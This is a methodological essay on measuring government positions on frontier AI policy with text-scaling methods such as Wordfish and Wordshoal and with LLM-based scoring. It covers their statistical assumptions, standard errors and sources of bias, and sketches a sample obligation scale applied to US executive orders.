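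We can also work backwards from counts to a position. If a new text uses the neutral word about 7.4 times, its α is about 0. If it uses the first word 10 times, its position is (ln 10 − 2) / 0.5, or about 0.6. A real text has hundreds of words that point to slightly different positions, and the best compromise is the ωᵢ at which

Σⱼ βⱼ (yᵢⱼ − λᵢⱼ) = 0,

where yᵢⱼ is the actual count. At that point the surpluses and shortfalls of the words, multiplied by their weights, cancel out.

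At the start, however, both the weights and the positions are unknown. Egerod (2016), in *Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations*, explains that the program gets its starting estimates from a singular value decomposition, a technique for finding the strongest pattern in a table of numbers. It then holds the word values fixed while finding the best α and ω for each text, and holds those fixed while finding the best ψ and β for each word. It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

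### Direction, units and the zero point

We cannot tell from the word counts which end of the scale is which. If we reverse the sign of every position and every weight, each product βⱼ × ωᵢ stays the same, and so does every expected count. Doubling all the positions and halving all the weights also leaves the expected counts unchanged, as does adding a constant to every position if we adjust the ψ values to compensate.

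Analysts usually scale the positions to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and choose two texts whose order sets the direction of the scale. A score of 0 is therefore the average for this collection, which is not necessarily neutral, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above that average.

This is awkward for a tracker that keeps adding documents. If three texts sit at 0, 1 and 2 on some fixed underlying scale, their standardized scores are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Adding a fourth text at 7 changes the first three scores to −0.93, −0.56 and −0.19. The third text's score changes sign although its wording is the same. Anyone who reruns Wordfish each month has to recalculate and republish the whole series.

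### From party manifestos to policy documents

Slapin and Proksch tested the method on German party manifestos from 1990 to 2005. They gave each party a separate position at each election but kept the word values constant, so that positions from different years would be on the same scale. The words that best separated the parties had strong political connotations, which suggests that the scale captured political differences. They compared their estimates of party positions with existing ones and concluded that theirs reflected changes in the party system more accurately. The results changed little when they used other statistical distributions or a different selection of manifestos.

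That last check shows that the estimates were stable, but the claim "more accurately" depends on a reader's view of what the German parties had done. Manifestos are also close to ideal material for Wordfish because they are long, cover much the same subjects, and serve the same purpose at every election. In *Semantic Scaling*, Burnham (2023) cites studies in which Wordfish worked poorly on social media posts and legislators' press releases, and concludes that word-based scaling is reliable only in narrow contexts.

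The best-documented use of Wordfish on policy documents concerns the European Commission, which invites comments before it proposes a law. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, Klüver (2009) scaled interest groups' submissions and compared their positions with the final policy to see which groups got what they wanted. In a case study, the Wordfish scores correlated highly with hand coding and with Wordscores. The method was attractive because influence is hard to measure and few researchers had studied it.

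Bunea and Ibenskas (2015) objected in *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups* that the submissions do not fit the method's assumptions. As Egerod summarizes their argument, comparable texts should come from similar kinds of authors in similar institutions, serve the same purpose and use the same terminology. A consultation, however, draws in trade unions, banks, consumer groups and national governments, and it usually covers several separate issues. Klüver answered each objection in the same journal and argued that none prevents researchers from using the technique successfully.

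To find out when Wordfish works, Egerod hand-coded 151 submissions to three consultations on financial regulation by whether each statement favoured more or less regulation. Egerod then ran Wordfish 46 times, removing a few documents at a time, and measured how well its ranking matched the hand coding. The rank correlation averaged 0.28 and ranged from −0.34 to 0.87. On a consultation about penalties for financial firms, the correlation was slightly negative with all 48 documents included and reached 0.87 only after many were removed.

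Removing documents helped mainly because Egerod kept only those by the most common type of author in each consultation, which left a more uniform set. Having more documents also helped, other things being equal, and longer documents improved the match. Removing very common words did too, although for AI policy that step risks deleting "not" and "should".

These results support Bunea and Ibenskas more than Klüver. A researcher would normally start with the full sets of documents, and two of the three gave useless rankings. The figure of 0.87 is the best of 46 attempts, and without hand coding nobody would have known which attempt to trust. Even in the best run on venture capital, Wordfish misplaced the Commission, which would spoil any estimate of who had influenced it. It also misplaced a Bulgarian trade association whose submission mostly described how the current rules worked in Bulgaria.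 Executive orders often describe existing policy at length too, and Wordfish would count those words like any others.

A search of preprints posted since 2025 found no study that applies Wordfish to AI policy, though it could have missed work published earlier or elsewhere. Carvão and colleagues instead used keywords, topics and similarity to a rubric. The closest study may be Loehr's 2022 master's thesis, *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, which used computer-assisted text analysis to study how interest groups shaped the EU's AI Act through its public consultation.

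### What would separate one AI document from another

In *austin*, the manual for a program that runs Wordfish, Lowe admits to "some heroic assumptions about language generation". Wordfish assumes, among other things, that the texts differ along one dimension and that the words in a text are independent of each other once we know its position. For a series covering several years, the word values must also stay constant and the texts must be of a comparable kind.

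Wordfish's assumption of a single dimension is its most doubtful one for AI policy. A government's documents can differ in concern, obligation and pace, which a single scale would mix together, and they also differ in much else. In *Measuring political positions from legislative speech*, Lauderdale and Herzog (2016) rank the causes of differences in word use, roughly from strongest to weakest, as language, style, topic and position. The stronger causes tend to mask the weaker ones.

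In an invented example of how this happens, four texts of equal length (an order and a speech from each of two presidents) differ only in how often they use two words.

| | Biden order | Trump order | Biden speech | Trump speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shall" | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| "safety" | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Wordfish has only one dimension to explain these counts. To measure how much a word's counts vary, we can take each count's squared distance from the word's average, divide by that average, and add up the results. This gives about 34 for "shall" and 2 for "safety". Wordfish will therefore put the two orders at one end of the scale and the two speeches at the other, because the difference between orders and speeches accounts for far more of the variation. The difference between the presidents, which we wanted to measure, will hardly affect the scores.

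Using only executive orders removes most of this problem, but the orders still differ in subject. Trump's order of December 2025 is about state laws, and the June 2026 order is mostly about cybersecurity. A scale that separated them would probably run from words about states and litigation to words about networks and vulnerabilities, and an analyst could easily mistake the cybersecurity end for concern about risk.

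One remedy is to divide the documents by subject before running Wordfish. *Party election programmes signalling policies and salience of specific policy domains* sorted the sections of the German manifestos into policy areas by heading, measured attention by section length, and ran Wordfish on each area separately. A researcher could extract only the passages about what developers of frontier models must do, but that would leave very little text and few documents to compare. With 4 orders and 2,000 different words, Wordfish estimates about 4,000 parameters from 8,000 counts, whereas 25 documents would give it 50,000 counts for almost the same number of parameters.

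Dividing the texts by subject also doesn't help Wordfish distinguish an order that creates a testing duty from one that abolishes it. A method Däubler and Benoit developed for another purpose could help. They ran a variant of Wordfish on counts of hand-coded categories in party manifestos instead of counts of words. If coders had separate categories for "imposes a testing duty" and "removes a testing duty", the two orders would have different counts. But most of the work would then be in the coding, and with only a few categories it might be simpler to report the counts.

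Changing word use is a separate problem in the US record. After the renaming of AI in September 2026, federal documents will share a very frequent term that earlier ones lack, and Wordfish could easily turn that difference into a separate dimension. Merging the two terms before counting would fix this case. For gradual changes, *Time-dependent Poisson reduced rank models for political text data analysis* (Jentsch, Lee and Mammen, 2020) develops related models whose parameters can vary over time. *CommunityFish* (2023) instead bases the scale on groups of related words.

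### Why the standard errors come out too small

Wordfish usually reports its positions with impressive precision. If we take the word values and the length of the text as known, the standard error of a position is about

1 / √(Σⱼ βⱼ² λᵢⱼ).

If a text has 1,000 scored words, all with weights of 0.5 or −0.5, its estimated position has a standard error of 1/√250, or about 0.06, which is very small on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.

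Like the Wordscores formula, this one treats every word as independent evidence, but writers repeat themselves. Once a lawyer has defined "covered frontier model", the phrase recurs throughout the order. In a Poisson distribution, the variance of a count equals its mean. If repetition makes the variance five times the mean, the true standard error is √5 times the reported one, or about 0.14.

Some variants loosen the assumption. Däubler and Benoit used one that replaces the Poisson with a negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance to exceed the mean. *Poisson reduced-rank models with an application to political text data* (Jentsch, Lee and Mammen, 2021) shows that related models can tolerate certain correlations between word counts. Both are improvements, but Lauderdale and Herzog identify a deeper problem, which is that drawing a new sample of words does not correspond to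 anything that could have happened in politics. A senator might have given a different speech or spoken in a different debate, and the equivalent for executive documents would be a different set of orders or a redrafted section. Leaving out one document at a time, or resampling whole sections, would better show how far to trust a position, though with four orders the result would probably be discouraging.

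### Reading the extreme words

To find out what a Wordfish scale measures, a researcher sorts the words by weight and reads those at both ends. Checking word frequency also helps, because a word that occurs in only one document can get an extreme weight but have little influence on the other documents' scores, while a common word with a moderate weight may shift every text's score.

Lauderdale and Herzog demonstrate this on a US Senate debate of December 23, 2009, just before a party-line vote on Barack Obama's health care bill. Judging by their chart, Wordfish placed 35 of the 38 speakers on their own party's side without using party labels. Word stems such as "health", "coverag" and "preexist" (from "pre-existing conditions") marked the Democratic end, and "debt", "deficit" and "obama" marked the Republican end.

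But two Democrats who supported the bill, Kent Conrad and Max Baucus, landed at the far Republican end. The word list shows why. Conrad had announced that he would not talk about health care, and spoke about the national debt limit instead. Baucus was managing the debate for his party and kept rebutting Republican arguments about the deficit, so he used their vocabulary. The chart also puts a Republican, Christopher Bond, among the Democrats, a placement Lauderdale and Herzog do not discuss.

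Baucus's case is more worrying for AI policy, because a Trump order that criticized Biden's testing rules would shift towards Biden on the scale in the same way. The word list would show that testing terms had large weights, but someone would have to read the order to see that it used those terms to disagree.

On an AI scale, "hereby" and "pursuant" at one end would suggest that the scale measures genre, while "permits" and "transmission" would suggest data centres. Words such as "burdensome", "voluntary" and "catastrophic" would be better evidence that it measures attitudes to risk. But people easily find a story in a list of words, and a word can be associated with an opinion without expressing it. In Burnham's example, Americans in the South say "y'all" more often and tend to think less of Joe Biden, so a method based on word counts could treat "y'all" as criticism of him. Presidents'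 speechwriters have verbal habits too. A sensible precaution is to list beforehand the words that would indicate concern, then delete suspicious words from the texts and run the program again. If deleting "cyber" moves the June 2026 order back beside the December 2025 order, the scale was mostly measuring subject matter.

### Wordshoal: scaling one debate at a time

Lauderdale and Herzog's solution, Wordshoal, keeps the subject constant by comparing people only with others who spoke in the same debate. It first runs Wordfish on each debate separately, so a word can have a different weight in each one. For example, "debt" can distinguish one side from the other in a health care debate but is of little use in a budget debate, where everyone uses it.

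The second stage looks for a common pattern in these separate scales. If ωᵢₘ is the position of speaker i in debate m, the model is

ωᵢₘ = aₘ + bₘθᵢ + error,

where θᵢ is the speaker's general position and bₘ is how closely the debate follows the general scale. A negative bₘ simply reverses a debate whose scale happened to come out the wrong way round. A bₘ near zero means that the debate divided people along some unrelated line, so the model largely ignores it. In the Irish parliament of 2007 to 2011, the size of bₘ ranged from 0.94 for a bill on welfare and pensions to 0.001 for one on wildlife.

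When Lauderdale and Herzog combined each Irish member's speeches into one text and ran plain Wordfish on them, the scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with membership in the governing coalition, compared with 0.94 for Wordshoal. For the previous parliament, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.89. Wordshoal's uncertainty intervals were also more realistic, because they depend on how many debates a member joined and how consistent the member was across them.

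The scale measured support for the government rather than left-right position. The Green Party's average position was close to that of the largest opposition party until the Greens joined the coalition, when it became almost the same as that of the largest governing party. We cannot tell from the analysis how far the Greens' views on policy had changed. A similar scale for Congress might mainly measure support for the president, even if it were based only on debates about AI.

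Wordshoal suits any setting where several people address the same question and then address another one together. Truscott and Romano (2025) have used it on judicial texts. It could work for congressional debates or hearings on AI if enough of the same members took part in several of them. Lauderdale and Herzog required at least five speakers in each debate and had hundreds of debates from each parliament they studied.

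Executive documents lack this structure. A president signs an order alone, with no rival order on the same subject from the same day for comparison. Lauderdale and Herzog's version also gives each speaker one fixed position for the whole period, so the US government would get a single score for 2023 to 2026. They note that the model could let the general position change over time, but that would require far more debates than a series of executive orders can supply.

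International meetings come closer to meeting Wordshoal's requirements, because many governments speak at once. Each AI summit could count as a debate, with the Biden and Trump administrations as separate speakers. But there were only four summits between 2023 and early 2026, and the two administrations never attended the same one. They could be compared only through the other governments, so any estimate of how far the United States had moved would depend on those governments' positions not having changed.

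## Scoring stance with large language models

Wordscores and Wordfish use word counts, so an order that abolishes a safety test can look much like one that creates it. A large language model processes whole sentences and can usually distinguish the two. The researcher also chooses the dimension in advance and states it in the question, instead of working out afterwards what a scale measures.

The four main procedures are to ask the model for a number, ask it to choose between two passages, ask it for a label, and ask several models the same question and combine their answers.

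### Rating sentences and averaging

The simplest procedure comes from Le Mens and Gallego, published in *Political Analysis* in 2025. The researcher splits a document into sentences and sends each one to a model with a question, such as where the sentence stands on economic policy from 0 ("Extremely left") to 100 ("Extremely right"). The model returns a number, or "NA" if the sentence is about something else. The document's position is the average of the numbers.

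They tried this on four tasks. The table shows how closely the scores correlated with each benchmark. It includes results from *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026), which reran the manifesto and speech tasks with GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model. The GPT-4o results are now mostly of historical interest.

| Task | Benchmark | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-6 Luna, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 899 tweets by members of Congress, left to right | About 20 crowd ratings per tweet | .92 | Not rerun |
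| 98 US senators, from 100 tweets each | Roll-call votes | Above .90 for the best models | Not rerun |
| 18 British manifestos, economic policy | Sentence ratings by political scientists | .98 | .98 |
| The same manifestos, social policy | Sentence ratings by political scientists | .94 | .95 |
| 36 European Parliament speeches on coal subsidies, in 10 languages | Crowd ratings in six languages | .93 | .95 |

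An earlier method based on GPT-3 reached .92 and .80 on the manifestos, so most of the improvement came before 2025. Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download and keep, scored .97, .94 and .91 in the 2026 rerun.

The better models' lead in scoring tweets may come partly from leaving out hard cases. GPT-4o scored only 557 of the 899 tweets. GPT-4 Turbo had a higher correlation, .94, but scored only 469. BERT, an older kind of language model trained on about a million tweets, had to score every tweet and reached .78. Two weaker LLMs that skipped very few, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, reached .76 and .80. Skipping the hard cases was reasonable, since many human raters had also marked those tweets as "Not Applicable", but it makes the comparison uneven.

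Correlations were also lower within each party, and these matter more for a tracker of one government. GPT-4o's correlation was .92 across all tweets, but .68 for Democrats' tweets and .66 for Republicans'.

Averaging also works best on long documents. The British manifestos have about 1,000 sentences each. If the error in a single score has a standard deviation of 15 points and the errors are independent, the average of 400 relevant sentences has a standard error of 0.75 points. For an executive order with 12 relevant paragraphs, the standard error is 4.3 points, and for the difference between two such orders it is about 6. Averaging does not reduce a bias that affects every sentence.

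Le Mens and Gallego found that scoring a manifesto sentence by sentence gave more accurate positions than sending it whole in one prompt, though the single prompt takes less effort. For senators' tweets, the choice of method made little difference.

### Comparing passages in pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two texts is stricter than to score either one. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* cites earlier work in which human coders' paired comparisons gave more reliable scores than experts' direct ratings. The same approach works with an LLM. The researcher shows it two passages, asks which would bind developers more strictly, and repeats the question for many pairs. A ranking model then turns the answers into a scale.

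The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, applied to ChatGPT's comparisons of US senators. If λᵢ is the position of passage i, then

log [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = λᵢ − λⱼ,

which is the same as

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λᵢ − λⱼ))).

Two passages with the same position each have a 50% chance of winning. If one is 1.1 units stricter, it should win 75% of the time. The software estimates the positions that best fit all the wins and losses. As with Wordfish, only the differences between positions matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

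The order of the passages is easier to trust than the distances between them. If the LLM's choices never contradict each other, each passage beats every passage below it, and the formula fits better the further apart the positions are, without limit. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues used a bias-reducing version of the estimation, and other researchers use Bayesian priors. Either way, the spacing depends partly on the correction and on how often the LLM contradicted itself. A researcher could learn that Trump's June 2026 order is stricter than the December 2025 order without learning much about how far policy moved.

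The number of pairs grows quickly, from 4,950 for 100 passages to 19,900 for 200, but they don't all need to be judged. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) used human judgements of 934 pairs to rank 100 arguments, about twice the 460 or so that theory suggests. Cost has also become less of an obstacle. Denney and DiGiuseppe paid the equivalent of $0.012 per thousand comparisons of short survey answers with GPT-6 Luna, at the discounted price for non-urgent jobs. At that price, comparing all 19,900 pairs would cost about 24 cents. Paragraphs of an executive order are longer than these answers, but even at twenty times the price, comparing them all would cost less than five dollars.

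It is less clear whether paired comparison works better than direct rating. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite an earlier finding, by DiGiuseppe and a co-author, that different LLMs agree more closely when they compare survey answers in pairs than when they rate each one from 0 to 10. But Denney and DiGiuseppe point out that models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) criticizes studies of one approach for often leaving out a proper comparison with the other.

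To score government documents, the researcher should have the model compare passages from them rather than the names of politicians or administrations. Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the names of two senators and asked which was more conservative. Asking whether the Biden or Trump administration was stricter on AI would similarly test what the model had learned about the two administrations in training, and would miss any order issued after that training.

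### Classifying statements and estimating a position from the labels

Burnham's Semantic Scaling treats a collection of texts like a survey. The researcher lists statements about the opinions a text might express, and a language model decides whether a person reading each text would conclude that each statement is true. For AI policy, one statement might be "This text requires developers to test models before release" and another "This text removes or rejects such a requirement". The researcher then counts how often each author expressed each opinion.

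An ideal-point model, of the kind political scientists use to place legislators by their votes, converts the counts into positions. If author i wrote yᵢ texts and xᵢⱼ of them express opinion j, then

xᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(yᵢ, pᵢⱼ), with log [pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = δⱼ + αⱼθᵢ.

Here θᵢ is the author's position, δⱼ is how common the opinion is, and αⱼ is how strongly expressing it depends on position. Burnham counts each topic once for liberal statements and once for conservative ones, because the same person can make both. For example, someone may post that they are "pro-life" and also oppose a six-week abortion ban.

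Burnham tested Semantic Scaling in 2023 with DeBERTa, a small open model. For 433 members of Congress, the scores correlated at .95 with positions estimated from their votes. For 10,000 Twitter users, they correlated at .90 with Tweetscores, which infers ideology from users' networks. Burnham then had a research assistant read a sample of tweets from the 100 users on whom the two methods disagreed most. The assistant's judgements correlated at .75 with Semantic Scaling and only .18 with Tweetscores. This is good evidence that the labels captured what people wrote, but a test based on reading tweets favours a method that also uses them.

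The choice of statements strongly affects the scores. When Burnham included every statement, a group of very progressive House Democrats scored as surprisingly moderate because they often criticized their own party's leaders. Mixing statements about safety rules with criticism of the Biden administration could distort an AI scale in the same way.

The formula can also make a change in attention look like a change in position. Suppose a government publishes 100 passages a year. In the first year, ten are about testing, and eight of those support a testing duty. In the second year, 40 are about testing, and 32 support the duty. Support is 80% of the testing passages in both years, but it rises from 8% to 32% of all passages. Opposing passages, which are counted separately, also rise from 2% to 8%. This moves the score in the other direction but may not cancel the change. Burnham mentions an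 alternative that divides by the number of texts on each topic, which is safer for a tracker.

With only a few presidential orders, the ideal-point model adds little, and reporting the counts themselves would be simpler.

### Pooling several models

A single LLM may have a consistent leaning that can't be detected from its scores alone, so Corti and Siraj used three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in their November 2026 study of environmental positions. The models scored every sentence of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election, separately for environmental protection and climate change. They rated each sentence's position from 0 to 5 and its relevance to the subject from 0 to 10, and had to quote the phrase that justified the score.

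For the 25 parties that also appear in a suitable form in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, the panel's ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.82 on environmental protection and 0.86 on climate. But the panel rated parties as greener than the experts did, by 0.74 and 0.83 points. Corti and Siraj attribute this mainly to the gap between what parties promise and what they do. Some of the difference must come from the models, since the excess on environmental protection was 0.48 for Claude but 0.87 for GPT-4o and Gemini, although all three processed the same sentences. The models also received each party's name, which may have influenced their scores.

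Keeping the two subjects separate was worthwhile, since the far-right AfD scored 1.65 on environmental protection but only 0.29 on climate.

Disagreement within the panel was a weak sign of error. Its correlation with the panel's distance from the experts was 0.36 for environmental protection and 0.43 for climate. The correlation was not higher partly because the models differed in how readily they scored a sentence at all. GPT-4o judged about 4% of sentences to be on topic, compared with 23% for Claude and 25% for Gemini. The panel disagreed most about a German satirical party, but each model had scored only one or two of the party's 43 sentences.

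Extra models, like extra passages from the same order, add less information than independent sources would, because the models learn from much of the same text. Averaging three models with equally large, independent errors would cut the error by 42%, but only by 14% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

*Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2026) also combines several models. The models first summarize a long text and then score it, according to *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026). A summary can connect a rule to a definition many pages away, which scoring each sentence separately cannot do. But it can also omit a short but important clause, such as the line in the June 2026 order that disclaims mandatory licensing.

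In a summary for the journal, Benoit and colleagues claim that LLMs locate policy positions better than experts do. Testing this claim requires a benchmark other than the experts' own judgments. One of their benchmarks uses the policy declarations of coalition governments, where the LLM estimates fitted standard models of government formation better than hand-coded estimates did. This evidence is useful, but only as strong as the models of government formation.

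### Comparisons with older methods and human coders

A search found no study that ran Wordscores, Wordfish and a current LLM on the same documents and checked all three against the same benchmark. The closest comparison is an appendix in which Burnham compares Semantic Scaling with Wordfish for members of Congress. A fuller test would be easy, since the 18 British manifestos and the experts' ratings are public.

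The indirect evidence favours LLMs over Wordscores and Wordfish. Wordscores agreed poorly with other measures in the test on 117 European parties, and Wordfish did too on submissions to EU consultations. The LLM panel's correlations with experts were above 0.8. The comparison is rough because the documents, subjects and statistics all differed, but the gap is large.

In *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, Parschan (2026) ran 17 methods side by side on German and American manifestos, speeches and tweets to measure how much the results depended on the researcher's settings. The study's main statistic is the share of otherwise unexplained variation that comes from a setting moving all parties in the same direction.

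| Method | Share of variation due to settings |
|---|---|
| Wordfish | .00 |
| Wordscores | .00 (interval .00 to .74) |
| Summarizing and pooling models (Benoit and colleagues) | .02 (interval .00 to .28) |
| Paired comparison (Wu and colleagues) | .08 |
| Rating and averaging (Le Mens and Gallego) | .09 |
| Semantic Scaling (Burnham) | .28 |

Parschan stresses that low numbers do not mean a method is accurate. A setting that moved some parties left and others right would not register, so the zero for Wordfish does not rule out that cleaning the text differently can change its results. The choice of model was one of the few settings that mattered for the LLM methods, and the wording of the statements also mattered in Semantic Scaling.

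Le Mens and Gallego calculated that the best LLMs of 2024 rated tweets about as accurately as the average of four or more human raters. Rating 900 tweets cost $1.50 with an LLM, compared with £1,626 with human raters. For the manifestos, the best LLMs' ratings were as close to the expert ratings as the crowd workers' average ratings were.

Large language models do not always outperform smaller ones. Denney and DiGiuseppe asked GPT-6 Luna to pick out news articles about conflict, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.14. ConfliBERT, a smaller model specialized in political conflict, had scored 0.68 in an earlier study. The prompts from the earlier study gave general-purpose models the name of the category without a codebook to define it. People also disagree about where "conflict" begins, so the result is a reason for caution about undefined categories as well as about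 the model.

### How governing parties talk about AI and work

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) is the largest study so far to use a large language model to score positions on AI. It examines how politicians discuss AI's effect on work, using 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 possibly relevant speeches, which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowed to 5,317 about AI and work. Gemini then labelled whether each speech presented AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and whether the speaker wanted regulation, support for adoption, training or compensation for workers. The prompt did not include the speaker's party.

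Gemini's relevance labels matched the lead human coder's on 97.8% of 538 speeches. They matched a second coder's on 85.8% of another 190 speeches, which the researchers chose for their difficulty. For speeches that both Gemini and the lead coder labelled relevant, the F1 score was 0.893 for threat and opportunity and 0.878 for the proposed response. These are good results for a multilingual task, but they do not measure how many relevant speeches the keywords missed.

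Support for adoption and investment made up 55.2% of the responses, and regulation made up 21.8%. An exploratory analysis found that 36.1% of the regulation category concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media, so a high score for regulation does not necessarily indicate concern about safety.

Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and favour its adoption, while opposition parties leaned towards presenting it as a threat and favouring regulation. This held after controlling for party type, country and year. They do not claim that taking office causes the difference. Parties that were already keener on AI may have been more likely to enter government. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to follow the same parties before and after they took office.

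If office has this effect, a party will sound more enthusiastic about AI after it wins an election even if its views stay the same. A tracker that compares the party's campaign speeches with its later speeches in government would then report a shift that is partly due to its new role. A forecaster should also expect a party to regulate somewhat less in office than its speeches in opposition suggest. Comparing Biden's orders with Trump's avoids most of this problem because both men signed them as president. The study is about jobs, so the size of the effect could be quite different for frontier risk.

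### A sample scale for obligation

A scale for frontier AI policy should define its levels by what developers have to do. The version below numbers the four levels of obligation described earlier.

| Score | What the passage does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Removes or rejects duties and commitments for developers |
| 30 | Asks developers for voluntary commitments |
| 70 | Requires developers to report to the government or test their models |
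| 100 | Requires a licence before release |
| No position | Does not address what developers must do or are free not to do |

Scores in between are allowed, such as 20 for a vague appeal to cooperate or 80 for compulsory tests with penalties. The instructions should tell the model to score duties on developers, not on government agencies. They should also tell it to score what a passage does, so that a passage repealing a testing requirement gets 0 even though it mentions testing.

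Here is the scale applied by hand to passages from Biden's Executive Order 14110 and Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

| Order | Passage | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14110 | AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" | No position | About concern |
| 14110 | Commerce "shall require" reports on training, security and test results | 70 | Mandatory reporting |
| 14409 | A voluntary framework with up to 30 days of access before release | 30 | Voluntary commitment |
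| 14409 | No authority for mandatory licensing | 30 | Rules out a licence but leaves the voluntary framework in place |
| 14409 | "Slashing the bureaucratic constraints that the prior administration placed" on developers | 0 | Approves of removing duties |
| 14409 | The best technology "deployed rapidly" | No position | About pace |

The passages that take a position average 70 for the first order and 20 for the second. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for the whole orders. One judgement can change an average a lot. Scoring the licensing disclaimer at 0, for example, would lower the second average to 10. A written rule for disclaimers would at least make every scorer treat them alike.

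The numbers attached to the levels are also somewhat arbitrary, so a finding that depends on them is weak. Suppose one document has two voluntary measures and another has a mandatory measure and a repeal. If voluntary measures score 30, the first document averages 30 and the second 35. If they score 40, the first document ranks as stricter.

Averaging scores works better for measuring concern than for measuring obligation. If an order contains one licensing requirement and nine voluntary measures, its average score is 37, but developers still need a licence. Reporting the highest score alongside the average, and having a person read the passage it came from, would help catch such requirements.

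### Passages with no position

On this scale, zero means that the government wants developers to be free of obligations, so a passage with "no position" shouldn't be scored as zero. For example, an order with three passages scored 80, 70 and 20 and a fourth marked "no position" averages 56.7 if we leave out the fourth and 42.5 if we count it as zero.

The second figure combines position with attention, because it equals the first figure multiplied by the share of passages that take a position, here 75%. If officials added six paragraphs about data centres to the order, the share would fall to 30% and the second figure to 17, although developers' duties would be the same. The first figure would stay at 56.7. Corti and Siraj also leave blanks out when they calculate position, but count them as zero when they calculate attention. Reporting position and attention separately shows which of them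 changed.

Leaving blanks out does not fully solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as a blank. If a model left the passage scoring 20 blank as too vague to rate, its average for the same order would be 75. Models can also score text that should be left blank. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* found that some models gave a political score to statements like "I agree".

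It helps to ask whether a passage is relevant in a separate step before scoring it. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2024) describe early experiments with GPT-3.5 in which they scored a senator's tweet only if the model first judged it ideological. This made the scores more consistent with the position the model gave the senator. A panel of models could vote on which passages are relevant and then all score the same ones, so that a difference in their averages would reflect how they rated the passages and not which ones they skipped.

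## Where LLM scores go wrong and how to correct them

A large language model's score for a passage can depend not only on its content but also on clues to who wrote it, information about later events in the model's training data, and the wording of the prompt. A constant error cancels out when we compare years, but several of these errors can change when the government or the scoring model changes.

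### Recognizing the author

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested whether a party's name affects how models label its statements. They reused 200 Austrian manifesto statements on immigration from an earlier experiment with human coders. Four models from OpenAI and Meta labelled each statement as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration, first without a party name and then with each of four parties named as the speaker.

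Naming the Greens raised the probability that the LLMs would assign a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the far-right Freedom Party raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. The human coders had reacted only to these two parties, but the LLMs also reacted to the two in the centre. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers used the same statistical model as the human study, naming the Greens raised "positive" labels by about 46 points for the LLMs and 22 for people. The newest LLMs they tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones.

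Using the author's name is not always a mistake. A promise of a "modern and objective" immigration policy probably means something different coming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But a tracker is supposed to notice when a government departs from its reputation. Suppose a model's score is 70% text and 30% reputation:

s = 0.7t + 0.3r.

If two governments have reputations of 80 and 20, identical passages from them will score 18 points apart. If one government's position then moves by 20 points while its reputation stays the same, its score will move by only 14. A tracker with this fault would exaggerate the change in January 2025 and understate the one in 2026.

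Names can also affect scores in tasks that have nothing to do with parties. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), telling an LLM that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed a business model raised the rating by 12 to 13 points compared with naming an unknown backer. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), AI agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names, and they gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex, so telling a model to ignore the author isn't enough.

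A safer approach is to replace names, order numbers and dates with neutral words. This includes names inside a passage, because *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found a relatively large bias when the target of the stance was Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. The researcher can then ask the model to guess who wrote each passage. If it usually guesses correctly, something else is revealing the author, such as a favourite phrase like "global AI dominance" or the model's memory of a famous order.

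Another test is to swap the speakers' names. If a passage about voluntary testing scores 38 when the prompt attributes it to Biden and 30 when it attributes it to Trump, the name changes the score by 8 points, and the average of 34 is a fairer score. This works only where the passage means the same thing whoever said it. Swapping the presidents in Trump's complaint about "the prior administration" would change its meaning. A model may also recognize a well-known passage despite the false name, so the test should include obscure or newly written passages.

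### Knowing what happened next

A model trained after June 2026 may draw on news that the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic. It could then treat the AI Action Plan's 2025 recommendation to evaluate frontier models as the start of a crackdown, although many readers at the time would have seen it as a minor concession. The 2025 scores would be too high, and the 2026 shift would look smaller than it was.

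Researchers have mostly tested a related worry, that models do well only on texts in their training data. Le Mens and Gallego therefore chose congressional tweets posted after GPT-4's training data ended, although some of the other models they tested, including GPT-4o, had later cutoffs. O'Hagan and Schein invented scenarios that could not have been in the training data and found that the models' judgements of political leaning agreed closely with their own. So LLMs can score unfamiliar text well, but these tests don't show whether later events covered in the training data affect the scores.

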